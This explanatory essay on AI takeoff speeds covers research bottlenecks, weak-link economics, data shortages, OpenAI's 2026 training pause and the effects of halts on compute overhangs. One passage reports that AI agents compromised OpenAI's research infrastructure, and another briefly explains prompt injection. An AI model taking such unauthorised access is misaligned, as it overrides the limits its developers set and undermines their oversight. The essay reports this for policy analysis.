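Faster research can also shorten the wait for the missing skill. If researchers would need 24 months to develop it and AI triples their speed, they need only 8. But if 6 of those 24 months are spent collecting data in factories, which AI can't speed up, the other 18 months shrink to 6 and the total is 12. However fast research gets, the total can't fall below 6 months. If the skill depends entirely on events in the outside world, the wait is still 24 months.

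The formula may underestimate AI's speed on the slow 30% of tasks. An AI that is only as good as a person at those tasks might still think 30 times as fast. If it did them at that speed, and the other 70% at 100 times human speed, research as a whole would be nearly 60 times as fast. But faster thinking doesn't shorten a training run, and quick decisions about what to study are of little use if they are bad.

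The extreme case is a single missing insight, such as the learning algorithm Byrnes thinks nobody has found. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* points out that the names are confusing, because AI is more capable at every point along the way in a "slow" takeoff than in a "fast" one. In a fast takeoff, people have only weak AI until shortly before the end, so they have less experience of the problems strong AI might cause.

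### Weak links in the economy

Economists use similar mathematics to study whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat tasks as *weak links*, meaning that having plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. A farm with unlimited tractors still can't produce much if nobody picks the fruit. A simplified version of their formula for total output, *Y*, is

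$$Y = \left(\sum_i \alpha_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}, \qquad \sigma < 1$$

Here *Y*<sub>i</sub> is the output of task *i*, α<sub>i</sub> is the task's importance, and σ, the *elasticity of substitution*, measures how easily more of one task can replace another. When σ is 0.5 and the α's add up to 1, this is exactly the bottleneck formula. Other values give very different answers when AI takes over 70% of the work:

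| σ | Total output if AI does 70% of tasks 20 times as fast | Total output if AI does 70% of tasks infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | 3 times | 3.3 times |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 123 times |

A small disagreement about σ can therefore lead to very different forecasts. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 study by Young that put a related quantity, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, at around 0.4 to 0.5. This estimate gives some support to the idea of strong bottlenecks, but it comes from an economy in which no machine could do most office work.

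Jones and Tonetti also calculated that American business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used. The weak links soon limited the gains from better machines on the same tasks, so most of the growth came from giving machines more tasks. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated each year, a measurement they call "heroic".

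In their model, firms automate a task as soon as a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker, so switching brings no immediate gain. Growth comes later, because machines improve faster than people. This is a reason to doubt the 31-fold jump, since an AI that only just matches researchers at the last 30% of their work would not speed that part up at first. The jump would happen only if the AI were far better than people as soon as it took over, as AlphaGo's successors were at Go.

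In Jones and Tonetti's projections of automation, growth takes a long time to speed up. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes and incomes become infinite around 2060, which means that growth has gone beyond what the model can describe. Even then, the explosion comes only when the last weak links disappear.

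These numbers are preliminary. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) says an earlier version of the work suggested that an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Coey thinks weak links are the main reason economists expect so much less from AI than the people building it do.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but disputes the dates. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth rises to 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, mainly because automation will happen sooner. Timing seems the right point to argue about, because a model fitted to 70 years of gradual automation would not predict a period in which AI learned most of the remaining tasks within a few years, as it did in mathematics.

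Weak links delay the benefits of AI but don't protect people from its harms. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they may even bring the risks forward. Large economic gains require AI to be good at nearly everything, but an AI that is superhuman only at software could help a criminal hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. AI may therefore become dangerous well before takeoff, and a late capability delays takeoff but not the danger.

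### Friction and missing data

The bottleneck formula assumes that the automated parts work well together. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) doubts this and expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. An intelligence explosion requires AI to keep building its successors, with each improvement larger than the last and no loss of efficiency. Lambert thinks that AI will become central to AI development, but that adding agents and computing power will also add waste and repetition.

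One source of friction is that agents can automate only a narrow kind of research. Autoresearch, a tool by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, lets agents run experiments to reduce a model's error on a test. Agents are good at improving a single number like this, but the best human researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert also points out that people don't always find a model with better scores more useful, which is Bodkin's problem of validity.

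*Post-training* is the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. Lambert says over 90% of the challenge in doing it well is getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. Agents that could do the easy tenth of the work instantly, but none of the rest, would speed it up by only 11% under the bottleneck formula.

Lambert, writing in March 2026, expected at least a year of rapid progress. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This is evidence against linear progress, though a single change of pace doesn't establish exponential progress either. According to Noahpinion, Garicano and Imas have also found that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last, so rising budgets could be hiding some of the friction.

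A shortage of training data could cause a longer delay. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a disagreement about whether AI can produce the data it needs. AI can already do so for mathematics and code, where a model can write thousands of problems and keep the ones whose answers are verified as correct, and its successor can train on them.

Tom Davidson of Forethought expects AI to get past the shortage by learning more efficiently. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, a tiny fraction of the practice that Waymo's self-driving cars needed, so far more efficient learning must be possible. An AI that quickly learned law, drug discovery and computer games from simulations would probably have found a general way to learn. It might then need only a little human data for physical work. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on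 outside data, and Davidson expects the market to solve the problem.

Reed replies that much of the necessary data doesn't exist. Experts keep much of their knowledge in their heads, and some facts depend on studies nobody has run. He imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. The company would first need months of recordings, the first attempt would fail, and researchers would have to learn how to use this new kind of data. He thinks such delays could stretch a takeoff by several years.

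AI companies already face a smaller version of this problem. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training exercises for several of them. To teach a model to resist *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads, his company needs people who are very good at such attacks, and few are available to hire. McIntyre warns that building exercises too fast produces "slop".

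Davidson and Reed mostly disagree about how much AI could shorten the wait. Money and better learning methods can help when experts are scarce, but they help less when results take years to appear, as they would for an AI learning to run a company for decades. Patel also thinks AI will need vast numbers of examples of experts at work in every field it is to master. Combined with his optimism about AI research, this suggests a superhuman AI researcher could arrive early while TED-AI takes considerably longer.

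### OpenAI's two-week pause

Developers can also delay a capability on purpose. OpenAI did so in the summer of 2026, and its September report includes rare data on what happened to the computing power.

On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used to run training exercises. It restored the service with much tighter restrictions, but for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, while other research continued. Computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply, and until 6 August most of what the Astra models used went to runs meant to test the new safety and security measures.

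On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra again because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. The other models had therefore been using nearly three times as much computing power as the Astra-class models, and the total fell by only about 2%.

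Closing a service that many projects relied on left chips idle or moved them to safety tests, whereas restricting one family of models mostly moved them to other models. Similarly, if one laboratory pauses, its researchers and customers may move to a rival, and the chips it would have bought will be available to others.

The pause's effect on timing is harder to determine because nobody can compare OpenAI with an identical company that kept going. Work on the other models may have produced ideas that later helped Astra, in which case the restriction caused less delay than one might infer from the 59.2% figure. It may also have been second-best work that researchers did only because the chips were available. The data cover a few weeks of one kind of training, so they are good evidence that chips move quickly to other uses but very weak evidence about how a long halt would affect a takeoff.

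### What keeps growing during a halt

The effect of a longer halt depends on what it stops. Suppose the supply of computing power grows 2.8 times a year, as in Bodkin's model, and better algorithms make each chip 3 times as productive each year (an invented figure). Together they raise *effective* computing power 8.4 times a year. Here are three ways to halt for a year:

| What stops for a year | Effective computing power afterwards | Progress lost |
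|---|---|---|
| Only the largest training runs | 8.4 times as much | Close to none, once the companies have trained a new model |
| Large training runs and algorithmic research | 2.8 times as much | About 6 months |
| Large training runs, algorithmic research and growth in computing power | The same | 12 months |

In the first case, the companies could train almost the same model after the halt as they would have had without it. They would skip the models in between, and the public would see a larger jump. The estimate is probably too pessimistic about such a halt, because researchers would miss a year of lessons from large training runs. The third kind of halt leaves no overhang of chips or algorithms, but it requires governments to control factories as well as laboratories.

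Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's position as a pause in frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment (the work of making AI do what people intend) are ready. By the rough arithmetic in the table, a one-year pause of this kind would delay AI by about six months if chip supplies kept growing.

A pause could be useful even if companies later made up all the lost time, because safety work can continue during the pause. Suppose researchers need 12 more months to make a certain kind of AI safe, and companies are seven months from building it. A five-month delay would be enough, provided the later rush didn't introduce a new kind of AI that needed different safeguards. The pause gives safety researchers more time before the takeoff, but a resulting overhang could leave them less time during it, when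 they could learn most from the systems they are trying to control.

This is an argument for pausing late. More capable AI can also help with safety research, as OpenAI points out, so a month of work just before the dangerous point may achieve as much as several months of work now. Waiting also has risks. Christiano worries that a company that built very powerful AI and then held it back would struggle to keep the system or the methods behind it from leaking or being stolen. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself, if an American company built one soon.

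*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), a series of lectures, recommends slowing down now, until companies and governments have the security and oversight that would let them stop later. This is a sensible answer to the overhang argument if they use the early slowdown to develop those safeguards. A laboratory that only waited would reach the same dangerous point with more chips and no better ability to stop.

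More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately "pacing" automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for it. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan warn that slowing AI would delay benefits such as new medicines, but they recommend preparing now in case a slowdown becomes necessary. They add that even with a slowdown, AI might progress faster than it does today. If automation made research ten times as fast and a rule held it to three times, the restriction would be severe, but progress would still be three times as fast as before.

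The AI Futures Project has worked out a much longer delay in detail. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 with the subtitle "Plan A", recommends a plan but doesn't predict that governments will follow it. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, only slow it down until the world is ready.

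In their introduction to an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox describe a verified agreement between the two countries to ban runaway intelligence explosions. The next decade is spent solving alignment, spreading the power that AI brings and keeping the process reversible. The economy still grows extremely fast during that decade, so the agreement limits one kind of AI development without halting the rest.

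That growth makes the limit harder to maintain. A richer economy can build more chips, and if computing power somehow kept growing 2.8 times a year, there would be about 30,000 times as much after ten years. A country that broke the agreement near the end of the decade could then train a model in days that would have taken years to train in 2030. To prevent this, the countries in the agreement would have to monitor how chips were used for the whole decade, because chips can quickly be switched to other work, as happened over two weeks at OpenAI.
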